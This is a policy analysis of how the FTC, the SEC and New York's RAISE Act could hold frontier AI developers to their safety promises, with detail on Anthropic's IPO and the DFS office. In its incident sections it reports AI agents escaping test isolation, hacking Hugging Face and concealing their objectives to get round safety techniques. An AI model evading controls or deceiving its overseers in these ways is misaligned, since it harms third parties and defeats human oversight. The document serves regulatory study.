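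The FTC has also acted on exaggerated claims about AI products. DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. Workado claimed that its software could detect AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy, but the FTC alleged that the figure was 53 per cent for general text. The Workado case came under the present administration, so the agency is still pursuing false claims about AI. But in December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. The order was based on what users might do with Rytr, and the FTC's new leadership thought it burdened innovation without a sound legal basis. The current FTC is therefore more likely to act against a developer that lies about its model than against one that describes its model honestly but whose model helps other people do harm.

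### The inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then reported that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers.

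In mid-October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, citing an unnamed source, that the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing materials and privacy statements. A deception case needs both kinds of document, so that investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its engineers had already written. Engadget's source also expected the FTC to seek testimony from top executives and later send demands to other AI companies.

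The FTC's inquiry may end without a case. When the FTC confirmed the inquiry, it did not say whether it had found any violation, according to Keith's (2026) *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. States can bring their own cases under similar consumer protection laws, and eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. They accuse the company of concealing certain risks and having inadequate safeguards, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*.

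The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when the developer has made no promise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In 2023 the FTC used this power against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly marked customers as shoplifters, and banned it from using the technology for five years. People whose records were copied by an escaped AI agent could not have avoided the injury either. But the FTC would have to show that the harm outweighed the benefits of the developer's practices, and for a catastrophe that has not happened, it would have to argue about probabilities. A deception case is simpler because the FTC can judge the developer's conduct against its own promises.

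### False statements to investors

Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, a company may not make a false or misleading statement of material fact in connection with a sale of securities if it knows the statement is false or is reckless about it. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. For something that may or may not happen, the Supreme Court told judges in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) to weigh the probability of the event against its size. If a developer's lax testing creates a 5 per cent chance of an incident that would cost it $20 billion, the expected loss is

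0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion

Few investors would think that unimportant.

The first SEC cases on exaggerated AI claims were much smaller. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled for $225,000 and $175,000. Delphia had told clients that it used their data in a machine-learning system to pick investments, but it had never built such a system. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC relied on rules that protect an adviser's clients. These rules do not cover a company's claims to its shareholders.

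Later cases involved claims made to a company's own investors. In January 2025 Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice ordering to drive-through restaurants, settled charges that it had claimed to remove the need for human order-takers when most orders still needed human help. It paid no penalty, partly because it was short of money. That April the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that workers abroad completed nearly all the purchases by hand. Nate was a private start-up, so these rules also apply to developers whose shares are not publicly traded.

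All these companies exaggerated what their products could do. A false claim about safety testing would be legally similar, but harder to disprove than a claim about a system that did not exist or about automated work that people actually did.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Securities law began to matter much more for frontier AI when Anthropic went public. The company submitted a confidential draft registration statement on 1 June 2026 and published the statement on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has not yet listed but was expected to in 2027, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*.

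Anthropic's S-1 filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, including the possibility that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company warns its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Models could also develop too fast for adequate safety measures, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company makes judgement calls about which models to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

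These warnings are candid, but they also protect the company, because an investor who loses money after a safety failure will find it hard to argue that Anthropic didn't disclose the risk. The warnings commit Anthropic to very little. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic agrees to embedded outside evaluators but makes any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.

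On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei spoke far more firmly. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", he said, for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes his promise not to bend to "business or political pressure". Because the promise to pace development depends on the company's own confidence, it is partly a statement of opinion. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, an opinion can still mislead investors if the speaker does not hold it or leaves out facts that undercut its basis. If engineers told him in writing that a model was escaping their controls and he expressed confidence the next day, his statement could be grounds for legal action.

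A registration statement carries stricter liability than a speech. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material falsehood in it without showing that the company knew. Damages start from the lower of the price paid and the offering price, and subtract what the share was worth when the investor sued. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83. If a court ever found such a falsehood and the shares had fallen to $60, the most that investors could claim would be

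980 million × ($83 − $60) ≈ $22.5 billion

Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else had caused part of the fall in share price, and investors would have to trace their shares to the offering. Still, the possible damages are far larger than the $400,000 that Delphia and Global Predictions paid together, which equals about three minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

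Risk warnings can themselves mislead investors. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that users' data might be misused when the company allegedly knew that it already had been. A developer that warns its agents might go rogue therefore needs to disclose any that already have. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that this liability makes a prospectus different from the public warnings Anthropic had given for years without legal consequences.

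### A promise to pause

Suppose a listed developer sells a coding assistant to businesses. It promises on its website to pause training of any model that exceeds its threshold for help with biological weapons until an outside laboratory approves the safeguards. In March, its own tests show that a new model exceeds the threshold. The developer tells nobody and keeps training the model for four more months.

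If the promise was that firm, the FTC has a good case. From March on, the company is not following the practice its website describes, and a reasonable customer would take the words literally. The company would probably argue that the promise was not material, because a business that wants a coding assistant cares about price and accuracy, and hardly any customers had read the safety page. The FTC would then look for sales presentations that quoted the promise, or a hospital that had asked about it before signing.

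The SEC would need to show that executives knew about the March result or recklessly ignored it. An email showing this would be enough. The SEC would also want a statement that reached investors while the promise was false. Repeating the promise on a results call in May would be stronger evidence than leaving an old page online. Investors who sued for themselves would also have to show a loss. Breaking the promise may have raised the share price by getting a better model to market sooner, and the loss would come only when the truth emerged and the price fell. Securities law would then compensate shareholders, but not people the model had harmed.

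Now suppose the company had written that it "intends to pause where appropriate, taking account of competitors' progress". If a competitor is ahead in March and the company carries on, it has done roughly what it said it might do, so a regulator's deception claim would be hard to win. Investors who sued would do no better. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled shareholders by promoting a code of ethics that its chief executive broke, because the code expressed aspirations. The FTC or the SEC could still win with evidence that the stated intention was false from the start, such as a message from the chief executive saying that the company would never pause.

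A company that withdraws the firm promise in February and crosses the threshold in March has not broken it, provided the company has told the public and removed the promise from its sales material. Withdrawing it in April would not excuse the training done in March. There is also some doubt about whether a withdrawal applies to customers who paid for a year in January because of the promise. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, with changing its privacy policy and then renting out data it had collected under the old one. The agency could argue that a safety promise also protects people who have already paid, though this would stretch a precedent about data a long way.

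Anthropic withdrew a safety promise in February 2026. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, replaced that promise with a safety roadmap, published risk reports and some external review. The company no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Tech Trenches' blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* complains that, before filing to go public, the company gave up the only commitment that had bound it.

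The complaint has moral force but would not support a case. Anthropic published the new text, with a new version number and a list of changes, more than three months before it submitted its draft filing and nearly nine months before it sold shares to the public. Someone who bought shares in November could read what the company had stopped promising. An agency bringing a case about the earlier period would need evidence that Anthropic had already broken the old promise or had kept advertising it after February. An investigator would first have to establish which version was in force on the day in question, because the policy has kept changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

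### Whether liability rewards vague promises

The main objection to this route is that enforcement could leave the public with weaker promises than it had before. In the example, the developer that made a firm promise risks action by two federal agencies, while the one that hedged is fairly safe. A developer that promised nothing would be safer still. Companies' lawyers can see this and will advise them to replace "will" with "intends to" or to publish less.

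One reply is that companies make promises because they get something in return. A bank or hospital may refuse to buy from a developer that makes no commitments, and the buyer can write the promises it wants into the contract. This incentive works for promises that customers value, such as keeping their data private, but it is doubtful for a promise to pause development over biological weapons risks, which protects other people much more than customers.

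Vague wording is also a limited defence. The FTC judges the overall impression a company gives, so small print in a policy will not excuse an advertisement that calls a model "proven safe". Developers also have to make some specific claims to sell their products, including which tests they ran and what the results were. Because these claims are about present fact, they are not protected by the hedges that protect a statement of intent.

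A third answer, and the most convincing, is to require developers by statute to publish a framework with specified contents, so that a company cannot reduce its liability by publishing nothing. California and New York both require one, and New York law also bans misleading safety statements. A company could still fill the required document with modest promises unless the law also sets a minimum. The objection is largely right about purely voluntary promises. For those, agencies would do less damage by concentrating on false claims about tests and incidents than by pursuing a company that sincerely tried to keep an ambitious promise and failed.

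### The six questions for promises

Both agencies have clear authority over false statements on any subject, so neither has to reinterpret an old statute to address biological weapons or loss of control. This authority depends on what the developer has chosen to say, and the agencies lack it if the developer says nothing and no other law requires disclosure.

The FTC can act directly against almost any company that sells AI to Americans, while the SEC's power depends on investors. A broken promise about one model might be material to Anthropic's shareholders but not to Alphabet's, because Alphabet has many other sources of income. The SEC would have no power over a foreign developer with no American investors.

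Because the developer writes the standard, the FTC does not have to decide how much risk is tolerable, a problem that several other regulators could not solve. It only has to decide whether the company did what it said. But the standard may be poor, and a developer that honestly announces a reckless policy has not deceived anyone.

For the same reason, the agencies need less technical skill than a regulator that has to judge a model for itself. They can compel a company to produce records, compare documents, take testimony and hire an expert for disputed test results. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases that bring in more than $1 million, which gives an engineer who saw the March result a strong reason to report it. The FTC has no comparable scheme. Both agencies usually act after the false statement, and may act after the harm as well.

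A first FTC order costs a company little, but a second offence can be very expensive. For a newly listed company, shareholders are probably the larger threat. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose pension funds had about $7 million of exposure to Anthropic, urged the company to postpone its offering until it had dealt with safety concerns. But Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Other investors who dislike how the company handles safety can therefore sue or sell their shares, but they cannot force a change by voting.

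Both parties support punishing lies about AI, and administrations of both have brought such cases. Using the same powers to slow AI development probably has less support. President Trump called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX" in September 2026, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership than with regulation. An FTC case over a false claim to have tested a model would fit this policy reasonably well, but a case that forced a leading American developer to keep a promise to pause would be much harder to bring.

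## New York's financial regulator as supervisor of frontier AI developers

The FTC and the SEC can punish a developer for breaking a safety promise but cannot require it to make one. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them for breaking it. Legislators assigned the law's day-to-day administration to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's financial regulator. Unlike a bank examiner, DFS will have direct authority over large AI developers outside finance, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes.

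### From a tougher bill to an office in DFS

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It required developers to test before release whether a model created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The bill also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output. Developers had to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

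Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Legislators then replaced the text with one much closer to California's SB 53, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text dropped the test for unreasonable risk and created the office in DFS. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, though Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) still prints the superseded clause with the old figure.

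Dropping the risk test answered one fair criticism. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* had objected that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. Under the final text, she mostly compares a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, but the law no longer includes a test of whether a model is too dangerous to release.

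The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) has more experience of watching companies before anything goes wrong than California's Office of Emergency Services, which has the equivalent job in that state and whose main experience is in responding to disasters. Jones Walker credits DFS with a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. Its Part 500 regulation already gives financial firms 72 hours to report a cybersecurity incident, the same period as in the RAISE Act. The cybersecurity orders DFS lists include one against Robinhood Crypto and one against the cruise line Carnival, which it had authority over because Carnival held licences to sell insurance.

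Virtual currency is a closer precedent, because the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) had to learn to supervise an unfamiliar technology. In 2015 it used its general powers under state financial law to require most virtual-currency businesses to get a licence (*N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 102.1*). It later proposed billing those businesses for the cost of supervising them, partly to "continue adding top talent", according to Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense*. A business that didn't pay within 30 days could lose its licence. The RAISE Act uses the same kind of funding but doesn't create a licence that DFS could withdraw.

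### Who is covered, and what they must publish

The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates two classes of company. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it covers a Californian developer whose chatbot New Yorkers use. It exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research.

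The hypothetical developer in the payments example had $3 billion from investors and $400 million in revenue. If it used more than 10²⁶ operations to train its next model, it would become a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It would not need to register or publish a safety framework. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could train a very dangerous model and have only these lighter duties.

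A large developer's framework must describe in detail how the company handles ten subjects. They include:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does when a model crosses one;
- its use of outside assessors;
- the protection of unreleased model weights from theft;
- its response to critical safety incidents;
- risks from its own internal use of models, including models that get round its oversight.

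The company must review the framework every year. With each new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The act covers the nerve gas question, which data regulators and data-centre inspectors had no power to address. It exempts information that is already public in a similar form, such as a passage in a chemistry textbook.

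Legislators specified what companies must address but not the standards they must meet. For example, a company has to define a threshold for biological weapons but may set it as high as it likes. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, but could perhaps comply by saying that it rarely uses them.

### Incident reports and internal use

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the DFS office within 72 hours of concluding that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If an engineer finds clear evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday, the report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if a company committee doesn't confirm the incident until that afternoon. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

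The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

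An attack in July 2026 shows how much the definition might miss. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, mostly copies of an unreleased model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

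If the act had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it met one of the four definitions. Because the attack caused no deaths or injuries and less than $1 billion in damage, only the definition about deception could apply. The agents did get round OpenAI's controls, but officials would have to show that the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI itself and that this revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute both points. A developer would not have to report a spy who copied a frontier model and hurt nobody. The June 2025 bill was broader because it included events that created a demonstrably higher risk of critical harm.

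The quarterly summaries may prove more useful than the incident reports. Every three months, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Companies often run more advanced models in-house than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. DFS guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each quarter ends, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), though a developer may propose a different schedule. The requirement covers only assessments a developer has made, so a company that assesses these risks once a year may have nothing to summarise in the other three quarters.

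Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. From 2028, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed and any changes it recommends to the act.

### Registration, fees and new rules

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. *Section 1428* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the statement to name the company, its main owners and three people who will answer official questions. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other details change.

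This resembles a bank licence, but a bank supervisor can refuse to license a badly run bank. The act gives the office no power to reject a statement because the developer's model is dangerous or its framework is poor.

Developers will share the office's costs "pro rata", though the act does not specify whether this depends on revenue, computing power or something else. New York's budget sets aside $10.4 million for the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If the office cost that much each year and five developers shared it equally, each would pay

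$10.4 million ÷ 5 = $2.08 million

a year, which is more than the maximum penalty for a first violation. Fees make the office less dependent on the state budget, but with so few companies paying, each will care a great deal about how the office spends the money.

The office can also make rules to implement the act, and may consider new reporting or publication requirements to improve safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to require reports of stolen model weights even when nobody has been hurt. It would have more trouble justifying rules that set risk thresholds, because legislators mentioned reporting and publication and had removed the earlier bill's test for unreasonable risk.

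### How voluntary texts become binding

The act requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and under New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) the attorney general can sue a developer that does not.

The developer in the earlier example promised to pause training above its biological weapons threshold and then carried on. If that promise is in its framework, New York's attorney general needs to show only that the developer broke it, not that it mattered to customers or misled investors. This makes promises that protect people outside the company's customer base as enforceable as those made to protect customers.

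A promise to pause "where appropriate" would still be hard to break, and a developer can change its framework at any time. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose a developer removes its promise to pause on 1 March, its model crosses the old threshold on 10 March, and it publishes the new text on 30 March. The developer would argue that it had followed the framework in force on 10 March. The attorney general would reply that only the published framework counts. Her reading is better, since the act requires developers to publish and comply with the same document, but the office should settle the point in a rule. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The act would still have allowed this, but would have required the company to justify it publicly.

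The second clause lets the office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to New York's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead of New York's reporting rules. It must send the office a copy of each report, and it violates the RAISE Act if it fails to meet the federal standard. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* reproduces the clause from the state code, where the wording matches the bill.

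Suppose NIST published voluntary guidance that developers should report critical incidents within 48 hours, and the office designated it. A developer that had chosen to follow the guidance but reported after 60 hours would have broken New York law, even though it met the state's own 72-hour deadline. The guidance would not bind a developer that had chosen to follow the state rule instead.

This clause avoids the weakness of the Texas defence, which changes whenever NIST edits its profile. If NIST relaxed its guidance to ten days, the New York office would have to revoke the designation. But the clause covers only incident reporting. The office has no similar power to adopt federal guidance on testing for biological weapons or on how much risk is tolerable.

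### Who can punish what

The attorney general and the DFS office have separate powers.

| Duty | Who must comply | Penalty for failing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers | Attorney general can sue large developers |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Attorney general can sue large developers |
| Publish a framework and follow it | Large developers | Attorney general can sue |
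| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | Attorney general can sue |
| File a truthful disclosure statement | Large developers | Office can levy $1,000 a day |
| Pay a share of costs | Large developers | Office can levy a sum equal to the fees owed |

When the attorney general sues, the court can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. She can also sue large developers for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statements reasonably and in good faith. The office can levy its own penalties after notice and a hearing, without going to court. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

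Several press accounts do not clearly separate these powers. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) links the $1 million fine to registration in its headline. The Paypers (2026) and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) give the larger penalties and add that a spokesperson would not explain what the state would do to companies that failed to register. The statute sets the penalty for that failure at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) distinguishes the two sets of penalties.

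The headline could still be partly right. The attorney general may sue a large developer that fails to "transmit a compliant document", and the office's penalties are in addition to any others under the act. She could argue that a disclosure statement is such a document, though a court might decide that legislators would not have written a separate $1,000 penalty for a violation that already carried a $1 million one.

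The larger penalties are also small for these companies. Anthropic earned $3 million in less than half an hour in the third quarter of 2026. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. NIS2 requires EU countries to be able to fine cloud companies ten times that share, or 2 per cent.

The total depends on how a court counts violations. For n violations, if every one after the first counts as a later one, the maximum is

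$1 million + (n − 1) × $3 million

The act does not specify how to count violations. A company that skipped a promised test before each of five releases could owe $13 million if a court counted five violations, but $1 million if it counted one continuing violation.

Smaller frontier developers face no specific penalty for failing to report an incident, because the clause on enforcement by the attorney general covers only large ones. She may still be able to act against smaller developers under New York's Executive Law, which lets her seek a court order against a business that repeatedly breaks the law, since the RAISE Act leaves remedies under other laws in place. A court order might also be her best way to stop a large developer from continuing a practice for which it is willing to pay $3 million.

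### Preparing for January 2027

The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act, whose appointment Hochul announced in September 2026. DFS staff with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and DIGIT expected to hire more people within months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Gilman was previously general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, a security and compliance company. He is well qualified to check whether firms follow their own rules, but DIGIT will need other specialists to judge whether those rules would contain a dangerous model.

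DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November and must publish a list of registered developers. News coverage said that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to register by 1 January, but did not report that either had.

On the same day, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. More than 80 researchers will test AI systems using a state-backed computing network, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). Hochul said the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word". The centre will also help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, which will partly fill the office's gap in expertise. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. It can test a released chatbot, but not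 the internal models that the quarterly summaries describe.

A week later, Attorney General Letitia James created the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, will lead it. The unit was still hiring lawyers in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). In September, James had urged AI workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity. Such reports could be valuable because outsiders can seldom tell that a company has skipped a test promised in its framework.

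### Three states and a shared channel

California and New York require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer can therefore write one framework for both states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, compared with New York's 72 hours, and protects whistleblowers. Illinois' SB 315 has similar requirements and takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is independent audits of compliance, a stronger check than New York's reliance on self-reporting.

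Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. But each state receives its own reports. Keshav Narayan proposes that the states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing them this way would need no new legislation.

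New York law lets DIGIT share incident reports and summaries of internal risk with "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and doesn't limit this to agencies in New York. If a developer reported an incident to DIGIT on day three, California's officials could learn of it 12 days before California's own reporting deadline. States without a frontier AI law could also receive warnings.

Confidentiality is the main difficulty in sharing the reports with other states. New York exempts them from its freedom-of-information law, but it can't change another state's law. A journalist in a state with broader disclosure rules might be able to obtain a report that describes how a model escaped its controls. DIGIT would need an agreement with each state before sending anything sensitive, and could start with short alerts without technical details.

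DFS told banks in September 2026 that a powerful new model may be a reason to update their cyber-risk assessments. If a developer reports that its model has evaded controls, DIGIT could also help DFS decide whether banks need a similar warning. The act restricts access to reports on internal use to authorised staff, so bank examiners could not read them without authorisation.

### The threat from Washington

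President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. A president cannot overturn a state law by executive order, so to block the act, the federal government would have to persuade a court that it conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution.

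Developers could argue that New York is unconstitutionally regulating work done in California. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on pork sold in the state even though most of the farms were elsewhere. Developers might also object that the act forces them to express opinions about risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they handled hate speech and similar content. New York could answer that a safety framework describes how a company runs its own operations, but some of the required risk assessments come close to opinion.

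Congress could do much more damage to the act by passing a statute that expressly replaces state laws on frontier AI. New York's choice of an experienced regulator would not prevent this. Crowell & Moring reports that the majorities elected to Congress in November promise federal action on AI. Congress could instead set a federal minimum and let states go further. If a federal reporting standard were at least as strict as New York's, DIGIT could designate it and spare developers some duplicate work.

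### What kind of supervisor DFS will be

DFS has clearer authority over catastrophic AI risk than the other financial regulators because legislators named that risk in the statute, so it can address the risk of a biological weapon without having to present it as a threat to banks. Its formal duties also give it less reason to rely on the kind of informal pressure that the NRA alleged in *Vullo*, a case about the same department.

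The act applies to developers directly, but its heaviest duties depend on revenue, which is a poor measure of danger. It specifies deadlines and documents precisely and lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable. An official can easily check whether a framework covers all ten subjects, but would find it much harder to prove that a company had violated a vague framework.

DIGIT's limited access to information is a more serious weakness. Bank supervisors rely on both reports and inspections, but the act gives DIGIT only reports. It doesn't authorize DIGIT to enter a laboratory, question engineers or demand access to a model. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, and must keep the full text for five years, but the act doesn't say that DIGIT may read it. The June 2025 bill gave the attorney general and homeland security officials access to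 the unredacted text. Attorney General James can still demand evidence when she investigates, but an investigation begins only after someone suspects a violation.

The best argument for the design is that it can grow. DIGIT will start with a register of developers, regular reports and fees to pay for specialists, and must recommend any legal changes it thinks necessary. DFS has already built up supervision of one new industry, virtual currency. But DFS could refuse or revoke a crypto firm's licence from the start, whereas legislators would have to give it similar powers over AI developers.

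Small penalties could still influence developers if they worry about publicity. A company that has just gone public would not want to explain to investors why New York had sued it for ignoring its own safety framework, but a privately owned developer in a hurry might accept the fine as a cost of doing business.

Political support within the state is strong. The original bill passed both chambers with votes from both parties, and Hochul has said she will look for ways to build on the act.
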